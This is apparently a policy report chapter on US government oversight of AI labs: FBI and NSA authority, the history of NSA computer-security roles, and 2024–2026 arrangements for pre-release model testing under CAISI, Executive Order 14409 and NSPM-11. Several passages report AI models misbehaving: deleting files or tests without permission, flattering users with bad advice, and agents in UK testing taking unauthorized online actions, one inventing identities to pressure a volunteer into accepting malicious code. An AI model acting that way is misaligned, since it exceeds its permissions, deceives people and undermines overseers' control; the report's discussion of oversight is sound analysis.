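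Prosecutors could also consider charging him with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. They brought that charge against two former Twitter employees and another man. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes them as passing users' private information to Saudi officials. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted under a foreign government's direction or control, but not that the information was a trade secret. In February 2025 Bondi limited such charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*. Bugging a conference room for a foreign government would presumably qualify.

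A judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but he later won release on a $1 million bond. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), prosecutors then asked the court to jail him again, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials, and planned to argue their case at a hearing on December 3.

### Inspections at companies with classified contracts

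The FBI has no general power to inspect a lab's security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can inspect security, but only at companies with access to classified information. DCSA is part of the Defense Department and is not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. It oversees most cleared contractors, including those of many civilian departments.

A company that wants classified work must obtain a facility clearance and sign an agreement that lets the government review its security. Inspectors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can check how the company stores classified documents, protects classified computers and supervises cleared employees. They also examine whether foreign owners could influence the company. They normally give notice of a visit but can arrive without it. If they find serious failures, the agency can suspend or withdraw the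 clearance, and the company could then lose its classified contracts.

These powers depend on the company wanting to keep its clearance, and they mostly cover only its classified work. If a lab has a small cleared team in Virginia and trains its commercial models on unclassified computers in Texas, inspectors can examine the team's secure rooms and networks. But the clearance gives them no general right to audit the computers in Texas, even if the model weights there are the company's most valuable asset. DCSA has no power to inspect a lab without classified contracts.

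Staff vetting has a similar gap. Employees need a background check before they can see classified information, but most of a lab's engineers never need to see any. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, so the system would not normally cover a foreign engineer working on an unreleased commercial model.

A cleared company's duty to report spying is broader than the government's right to inspect. The company must tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, which would include the computers in Texas. Federal law generally does not require a company without a clearance to tell the FBI when its trade secrets are stolen.

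### What the FBI can offer and what it can compel

The guidelines let the FBI help protect people, facilities and information that foreign intelligence services may target. They also let it pass information to a private company when necessary to prevent a crime or a national security threat. Agents can brief a lab's executives on how foreign services recruit engineers, suggest better protection for model weights or warn about a particular employee.

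When the FBI warns a lab about an employee, the evidence may be classified, so agents might tell managers only that they are worried about that person. The managers could restrict the employee's access to model weights, but might be unable to explain why. If they treated the employee worse because of national origin, they could break employment discrimination law.

The FBI can compel a lab to provide evidence, but it has no general power to run the lab's security. The table leaves out emergencies and any special terms in government contracts.

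| What the FBI wants | If the lab agrees | If the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| To talk to staff | Agents can interview those who are willing | Agents can approach staff directly, and a grand jury can subpoena testimony |
| Access logs or personnel files | The lab can generally hand them over | A grand jury can subpoena them in a criminal investigation |
| Customers' conversations | Only under an exception in the Stored Communications Act | A warrant or FISA order, if the legal test is met |
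| To search offices or servers | Agents can search what the lab has authority to open | A warrant or FISA order |
| Better security, or the removal of an employee | Agents can advise | The FBI cannot order it |

A search warrant does not give the FBI continuing access to a lab. It specifies where agents may search and what they may look for, so a warrant for a suspect's laptop would not let them stay at the lab to watch for further thefts. A lab can search its own systems much more freely, but if it does so at the FBI's request, a court may treat the search as the government's and apply the Fourth Amendment.

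## How the NSA came to help private companies with security, 1984 to 2023

The FBI can advise a lab on security, but the NSA has some of the government's best specialists in attacking and defending computer networks. Its mission of protecting national security systems, unlike its interception work, requires it to deal openly with American companies, because the government buys much of its computing from them. When NSA engineers warn a company about a flaw in its software, the company knows the warning comes from the NSA, and the purpose is to fix the product.

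In the 1980s, the NSA had a role in protecting unclassified civilian computers as well as national security systems, until Congress objected.

### The 1984 directive

In September 1984, President Reagan signed NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of the government's communications and computers. The director could approve security standards and assess weaknesses, but could examine another department's facilities only if that department's head approved.

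The directive covered classified systems and unclassified government information whose loss could harm national security. The government was also to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies in protecting their own sensitive information. The NSA could supply these companies with security equipment, but the directive gave it no power to make them use it.

An NSA official later wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a short history by the privacy group EPIC. The directive addressed a real problem. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found that only five had some physical, technical and administrative protection. GAO's testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive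 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), called the directive a positive step but warned that agencies might not know whose rules to follow, since existing statutes already gave civilian departments responsibility for computer standards.

The dispute grew in October 1986, when National Security Adviser John Poindexter issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its definition of sensitive information included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data, among many other kinds. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on.

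Companies that sold access to databases were especially alarmed. The president of Mead Data Central, which ran the Nexis news service, said the new restrictions threatened to halt the industry. He also argued that unclassified information doesn't become more sensitive when someone types it into a computer. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the congressional committees.

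### Civilian standards go to a civilian agency

Carlucci's withdrawal did not satisfy Congress, because NSDD-145 itself was still in force. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill of that name, objected that the directive could give the national security agencies too large a role in setting civilian standards. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". The NSA's director, William Odom, replied that the bill would make the National Bureau of Standards duplicate work the NSA was already doing.

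Kammer supported the bill, although he acknowledged that the NSA had technical skills his bureau was unlikely ever to acquire. Congress therefore had to choose between the NSA, which had more expertise, and the bureau, which was more open. It put the civilian bureau in charge and let it use the NSA's expertise.

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) became law in January 1988. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for standards to protect sensitive, unclassified information in federal computers, including those that contractors run for the government. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it found them suitable. Agencies sent their security plans to both the bureau and the NSA for comment. The bureau could help private companies apply its work if they asked.

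Later that year the bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI. The 1987 division of responsibility was therefore an early version of the choice between making CAISI or the NSA the main tester of AI models.

The act didn't end the rivalry between the NSA and NIST. According to EPIC, a 1989 memorandum between them purported to give the NSA back much of what Congress had given NIST. It set up a joint working group that developed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have held the keys. EPIC campaigned against this arrangement, so its account isn't neutral, but the episode shows how an agency with most of the expertise can have considerable influence without formal control.

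### The 1990 directive and later law

In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with NSD-42, the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The NSA's director remained National Manager, but only for national security systems, including those that contractors ran for the government.

Bush's directive, NSD-42, left out the passage about encouraging and assisting the private sector. Reagan's directive had let the NSA supply equipment to private organizations in general, but Bush's mentioned only government contractors. It also provided no authority to "operate programs concerning security of systems other than national security systems". The NSA therefore cannot rely on NSD-42 to protect a lab's commercial servers, but the directive doesn't stop it from protecting them if another law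 or presidential instruction gives it the authority.

Congress kept the division in the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (U.S. Congress, 2014). The Department of Homeland Security oversees the security of most civilian agencies' systems, but most of its powers under the act do not cover national security systems. The act's definition of those systems is close to the 1990 one and excludes routine office systems, such as payroll, unless they hold classified information. The act also gives the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence authority over some other systems, including contractors' systems, if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on military or intelligence work. Executive Order 14028 of 2021 again left civilian networks with Homeland Security (text on govinfo).

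President Biden's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) strengthened the National Manager's role. It treated those additional defense and intelligence systems as national security systems and let the NSA's director issue binding directives when a system faced a threat. The directives go to the head of the responsible agency, even when a company runs the system. If the NSA found a flaw in a classified system that an AI lab ran for the Air Force, it would direct the Defense Department to deal with the flaw, and the department would have to get the work done through its contract with the lab.

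### The attack on Google and the ruling of 2012

In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack whose main targets were the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The company said it was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities", and it began encrypting Gmail traffic by default. On February 4 *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* reported that Google had contacted the NSA immediately after the attack. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, wrote that month that such collaboration was "inevitable".

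The same day, EPIC asked the NSA for any cybersecurity agreement with Google and for its communications with the company about encrypting Gmail. EPIC (2011) feared that the NSA was developing technical standards that would make it easier to monitor internet users. An agency that both intercepts messages and advises companies on protecting them has a conflict of interest.

The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The agency relied on a 1959 statute that exempts it from any legal requirement to disclose its functions or "any information with respect to the activities thereof".

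In May 2012, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the NSA's refusal to confirm or deny contact with Google. Writing for three judges in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, Brown (2012) accepted the agency's explanation of how its security mission extends to commercial products. The government depends largely on commercial technology, so the NSA looks for weaknesses in the products the government buys and may act on those that threaten government systems. Confirming or denying contact could reveal whether the NSA had investigated the attack on Google and whether it considered Gmail's security a threat to the government.

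EPIC argued that some of the records might be unsolicited messages from Google, which would reveal nothing about the NSA. The court held that it didn't matter who had made contact first, because any relationship with a company was an NSA activity. EPIC also pointed out that the NSA's security work was far less secret than its interception. Brown replied that the 1959 statute did not distinguish between the agency's missions. Press reports and a former director's remarks did not waive the statute's protection, because only official acknowledgment by the NSA could do that.

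The NSA did not have to search its files before refusing. The judges were also concerned that companies might hesitate to ask for help if the public could learn of it every time they did. They did not require the NSA to prove any particular harm, because Congress had already decided that disclosing the agency's activities was potentially harmful.

### What the public can learn about work with AI labs

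The ruling makes a freedom of information request a poor way to find out whether the NSA is working with a particular AI lab. If a journalist asked for NSA records about a lab's model that broke into another company's network during a test, the agency could refuse to say whether it had such records, even if the lab had asked for its help. The presidential memorandum directing the AI Security Center to work with willing companies would probably not change this, because the court held that publishing basic information about a program does not waive secrecy about its details.

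Requesting the records from CAISI instead might not help much. The 1959 statute protects information about the NSA's activities, and its wording isn't limited to the NSA's own files. The Commerce Department could therefore argue for withholding records of what NSA specialists did during a joint test, though its argument for withholding its own staff's results would be weaker.

The ruling doesn't prevent a lab from disclosing the relationship, but the lab may have agreed to keep it confidential and could not reveal classified information. The judges did not decide whether the NSA had helped Google or whether any such help was lawful. Anyone trying to learn whether an agency has stayed within its security mission at a lab will have to rely mainly on the company, official statements and congressional oversight.

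### Sharing information about attacks

Companies also worried that telling the government about attacks would expose them to legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, but it does not require them to share anything.

The act applies despite other laws, so a lab could share a malicious instruction from a customer's conversation if it helped to describe an attack, even where the Stored Communications Act would forbid this. The lab must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. The act would not justify handing over a month of ordinary conversations.

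The act made Homeland Security the main agency for receiving these reports. It let the president designate another agency, but not the NSA or any other part of the Defense Department. The NSA can still receive the information from Homeland Security, but a lab that sent a report straight to the NSA might not have the same protection from lawsuits.

The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, under the latest temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It first lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods in such bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict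 speech.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach their own extension to the same bill.

The uncertainty seems to have done only modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, although the uncertainty may have discouraged some organizations from starting. He thinks the act's definitions could already cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly. Without that change, a lab that detects thousands of accounts copying its model's answers may be unsure whether it has found a cyber threat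 or just a breach of its terms of service.

### The NSA's two centers

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with companies, particularly defense contractors. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced that the agency was creating the AI Security Center within the Collaboration Center. Opening an office does not by itself give an agency new powers, so the legal basis for each center's work depends on what its staff do.

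The Collaboration Center has the firmest legal basis when it protects contractors' systems that hold classified or other critical defense information, because these fall within the National Manager's role. It also works with industry to secure new technologies more generally. When the government uses a company's products, the NSA can rely on the reasoning it gave in the Google case. Otherwise, it needs another basis, such as a presidential instruction or another agency's request for technical help.

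The AI Security Center's work varies in the same way. Horizon reports that the center is supplying expertise for an NSA and Cyber Command study of how to deploy commercial AI models safely on the most highly classified systems. That work is clearly part of the security mission. The center also works with CAISI on evaluations, which it can do as technical help to the Commerce Department. The 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gives the center a broader basis for helping willing labs protect their technology, including models that no agency uses.

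### What the mission covers at a lab

The table assumes that the lab has agreed to any access to its own premises or computers.

| What the NSA would work on | Does the security mission cover it? |
|---|---|
| A classified network on which an agency runs the lab's model | Yes |
| A commercial model that an agency uses, or plans to use, on such a network | Yes, as a product on which a national security system depends |
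| The lab's own computers, where it trains that model | Partly: the NSA can look for weaknesses that might affect the government's copy |
| A model that no agency uses or plans to use | No: the NSA needs a further basis, such as NSPM-11 or a request from Commerce |

The third case is the hardest to limit. If someone tampered with a model during training, the fault could reach every customer, including the government. The NSA therefore has a good reason to ask how a lab protects its training computers. But almost anything at the lab might affect the finished model, so the NSA could use the same reason to ask about all of the company's research and staff.

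The mission can also cover some AI misalignment. The 2014 act defines information security as protection against unauthorized use, modification or destruction, among other things. The definition doesn't require a foreign attacker. If a model on a classified network deleted files it had no permission to delete, the agency running the network would have a security incident, and the NSA could help investigate. The case for NSA involvement would be much weaker if the model only gave users flattering but bad advice, because that does not by itself compromise a system.

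If the same model deleted files on a lab's commercial computers, the National Manager's powers would not apply. The NSA could still ask the lab what happened, since the government's copy might do the same thing, but the lab could refuse to answer unless a contract required it to.

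## Who tests unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

In 1987 Congress chose a civilian bureau over the NSA to set security standards for unclassified government computers. The government has faced a similar choice over AI models since October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI called for a memorandum on AI and national security. Presidents have made this choice largely without Congress. Biden put the Commerce Department in charge of most testing. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models have advanced hacking capabilities.

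No federal statute requires a lab to submit an unreleased model for testing, so all these arrangements depend on the lab's agreement.

### The division of October 2024

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, divided the testing among three parts of the government. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the government's main point of contact with developers. It was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy". The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop fast, classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was responsible for the nuclear and radiological tests. It had to show it could finish a first evaluation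 within 30 days of receiving a model.

The institute and the NSA both tested models for hacking ability, but only the NSA's tests were to be classified. Both could ask a model to find a flaw in widely used software. The NSA could also see how the model handled a flaw that only a few governments knew about.

Other agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. A lab would therefore deal mainly with civilians even when the NSA had run the test.

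The memorandum assigned testing for risks from system autonomy, roughly those of a model acting without human direction, to the Commerce institute and not to an intelligence agency. The institute's first tests had to assess, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. Of the tests the memorandum assigned, these came closest to covering misalignment, but not very close, because a model may be able to cause harm on its own without any tendency to do so. A test of autonomy might show that a model can repair software for ten hours without help, but miss that it deletes the tests it cannot pass. The NSA's tests were even further from covering misalignment, because they had to measure how much a model could speed up cyberattacks "if misused", which assumes that a person is giving it harmful instructions.

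The memorandum directed the NSA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and several other bodies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, and to look for partners in industry and universities. One of its examples was interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. NSA scientists could have studied misalignment under this instruction, but it didn't put them in charge of checking any particular lab's model.

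Agencies also remained free to test models they were thinking of buying. The institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited military or intelligence work.

### CAISI's agreements and the "knife fight"

The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 but kept its testing work. In early May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, which brought the number of developers to five. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

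CAISI soon took the announcement off its website. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The removal suggested that CAISI could not count on the president's staff for support, though it did not itself cancel any agreement.

The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides over who should evaluate new models. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had proposed a new center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Two months later, the office's acting director announced cuts that might have made such a center hard to staff.

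The best argument for giving the intelligence agencies a role was their knowledge of hacking. In April Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and other developers were close to matching it. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reports that Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. He also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

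Commerce could point to CAISI's two-year head start in building a testing staff and equipment. It could also argue that hacking is only one of the dangers. Uren notes that labs worry about models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, an area outside the NSA's expertise. He concludes that the intelligence agencies should help with testing where they have specialists but should not be in charge of it. That seems right, and it is roughly what NSM-25 already provided.

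By the second half of May, however, White House officials were planning an order under which the NSA might run classified tests of models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's sources.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump called off signing an earlier version of the executive order in May, hours before the ceremony. That draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access, and Defense One (2026) reports that industry had complained of overregulation. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, White House adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

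Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three bodies 60 days to set up the testing: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

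They first had to create a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the benchmark threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting Cairncross and the president's science adviser, along with CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Commerce isn't on this list. In the sentence that gives the director this power, "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. Most commentators have assumed it covers decisions on particular models.

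The second task was to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. It had to let a developer do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

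The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public release, though news reports often describe the period as running up to the public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on October 1. Government testers could have the model from August 2, about two months before the public.

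The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A lab should probably think hardest about the requirement on use, because a model that can find flaws in American software for testers can also find them in foreign software for the NSA's own operations. A lab that agrees only to the first use should put that limit in writing, which the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK never did.

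Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or other approval requirement for new models. The clause does not limit what Congress may require, or what the government may do under other laws such as export controls. News reports therefore overstate it a little when they describe it as a ban on licensing.

The order fills a gap in the NSA's authority. The agency's security mission does not clearly extend to a model that no government agency uses or plans to use, but the president has now instructed it to help assess AI models' hacking capabilities regardless of who uses them. The order could not override a statute, but no statute forbids NSA staff to test a model that its developer has offered them.

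### Refusing access but not the label

A developer is free to withhold a model but cannot decline the designation. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made this point in a post that Breaking Defense quotes.

In practice, a refusal could still delay the label. If a lab doesn't share an unreleased model, the NSA can't run its benchmark on it, and the order gives the NSA no power to take a copy. The ordinary limits on surveillance and searches still apply, and wanting to test a model isn't a ground for either. Once the lab releases the model, NSA staff can test it through a paid account or use a copy that an agency has bought, and the director can then designate it without asking the lab.

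The label has little direct legal effect. The order doesn't require developers of covered models to do anything, though it directs CISA to make access to those models easier, where appropriate, for agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. The indirect effects could be larger. Customers might hesitate to buy a model that the NSA has classed as an advanced hacking tool, and a later order or statute could attach duties to the label.

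The developer may never find out why its model crossed the threshold, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order contains no appeal procedure, and under section 5(c) it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that wanted to challenge its designation would have to rely on some other law and could have trouble showing a judge that a label without legal consequences had injured it.

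The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice culture a dangerous virus, or that constantly deceived its users, would fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking. A model that excelled at hacking would be covered even if it hacked only when its users had permission to ask for it.

Testers looking for hacking ability may still come across misalignment. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* describes results that Britain's AI Security Institute published in August. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. An NSA tester could easily see something similar while running the benchmark,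 but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the agency to record it, tell the developer or look for more cases.

### NSPM-11 and the end of the old division

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum on AI in national security that directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing labs protect their technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

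NSPM-11 therefore ended the 2024 division of testing without replacing it. Its public text does not mention the Commerce Department or CAISI, and Commerce is not among the departments it addresses. The June 2 order reassigned only the hacking tests.

| Task | NSM-25, October 2024 | The order and NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | Commerce's institute | Not assigned |
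| Classified hacking tests | NSA | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Unclassified hacking tests | Commerce's institute | Not assigned |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce's institute for unclassified tests; several agencies to plan classified ones | Not assigned |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | Not assigned |
| System autonomy | Commerce's institute | Not assigned |

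CAISI can go on testing for autonomy if a lab agrees, because NSPM-11 leaves untouched any authority that agencies have by law, and CAISI's agreements with developers don't depend on NSM-25. But no public presidential instruction now assigns it that work. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could divide the work again without the public knowing.

NSPM-11 comes closer to addressing misalignment in its rules for the government's own AI. Systems that national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerable means that people can shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllable means that they can monitor and correct it. A model that ignored its instructions and deleted an intelligence agency's files would fail both requirements. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence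 had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These methods could become the government's most detailed tests for misalignment, but the memorandum doesn't direct anyone to apply them to a commercial model that no agency wants to use.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include unintentional malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text.

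It is unclear how much "associated guidance" NSPM-11 rescinded. The intelligence agencies' interim guidance on AI models, which explains when obtaining a model also counts as collecting its training data, has the same date as NSM-25. If NSPM-11 rescinded this guidance, agencies have lost their shared interpretation of the rules, but the rules themselves, in Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General procedures, still apply.

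### Pressure on CAISI to stop publishing

On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI over national security concerns. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

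Budd did not object to the NSA's role and praised its "world-class" expertise. He argued that published results help people who are not cleared to see classified ones. For example, CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses could read about them before choosing which model to build on.

### The framework since August

The agencies met their deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On August 4, the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

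That leaves out open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most. If a lab discovers after release that a closed model is too dangerous, it can restrict access or add safeguards. It can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards. The NSA can download the weights and test them without permission, but only once everyone else can too. The order's definition of a covered frontier model has no exception for open weights, so the director could presumably still designate an open-weight model.

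The exclusion fits the administration's wider policy. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice "by planet Earth". He argued that regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, and called for a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information.

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, install it on government computers, or receive it for security testing. Kosiba didn't name the companies he was talking to or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. His remarks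 also didn't establish that the testing program was fully operating.

The ambiguity matters because the NSA is a customer for these models as well as a tester. *The New York Times*, as cited by Defense One, reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Buying a model for these purposes is lawful. But a lab asked for access needs to know whether the NSA wants to test the model or use it, since under the order the lab is being asked to agree to testing, and Kosiba was also talking about acquiring the technology for use. He added that people would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

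### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump signed an order that, according to a White House fact sheet, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The name change doesn't affect who tests models.

The same day he and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

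- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of these.

Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents.

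The accord addresses misalignment far more directly than Executive Order 14409, and it leaves that work to the companies. According to Mascellino, it gives no role to the NSA or any other intelligence agency. A lab could perhaps ask CAISI to be its outside evaluator, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* notes that it came as calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution"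 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

If a company dropped its outside auditor next year, the government could not use the accord to make it hire another. The company might have broken another law, depending on what it had told investors and customers.

### Secret tests and public trust

Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, makes the fullest case against the June order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). She objects that the public will not know where the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps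 records that courts and outside experts can eventually review.

Hickok also objects to the choice of the NSA, which has a culture of secrecy and which the order positions to help decide which outside organizations get the most capable models first. With a month's head start, a bank can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems while its competitors' systems are still exposed. However, the order's text leaves the choice of partners to developers and "the Federal Government", without specifying an agency, so the NSA's influence will depend on how the framework works in practice.

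She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify American AI. If anything, the designation marks a model as dangerous rather than certifying it as safe. But a foreign ministry might reasonably wonder what else the NSA did with a model during those 30 days, and the order gives the ministry no way to find out.

Supporters of the NSA's role cite its expertise and how early it can act. Its specialists study how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and they can build tests from methods that no civilian examiner has seen. If testing showed that a model could break into widely used payroll software, the software's maker might have a month or more to repair it before criminals had the same model. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to confirm such flaws and coordinate repairs. Supporters can also fairly say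 that no lab has to take part.

Hickok accepts one reason for classifying the benchmark, that a public version would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Another reason is that developers could train their models on published test questions, and the scores would then mean very little.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how many models the NSA has tested, how many it has designated or what rules protect a lab's information. The 2012 ruling on the NSA's contact with Google makes a freedom of information request unlikely to uncover any of this.

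The critics are more persuasive about secrecy, and the supporters are more persuasive about expertise. The two points are compatible because the NSA could run the classified hacking tests while CAISI ran the others and published what it could. Budd asked for something like this in June, three weeks after Trump rescinded the memorandum that provided for it.

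## Pressure on companies without intelligence powers, 1951 to 2026

The NSA has no general power to make a lab hand over an unreleased model or abandon a line of research. But other departments can withhold patents, export licenses and contracts, and a company that needs these may do what an official asks without an order. The government used both formal powers and informal requests to control cryptography long before AI labs existed.

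### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their work. The Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and to a few other agencies. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who willfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. Orders normally last a year, but the agency can have them renewed repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation.

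In April 1978 the Patent Office issued two of these orders on cryptographic inventions at the NSA's request. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. No court decided whether either order was constitutional.

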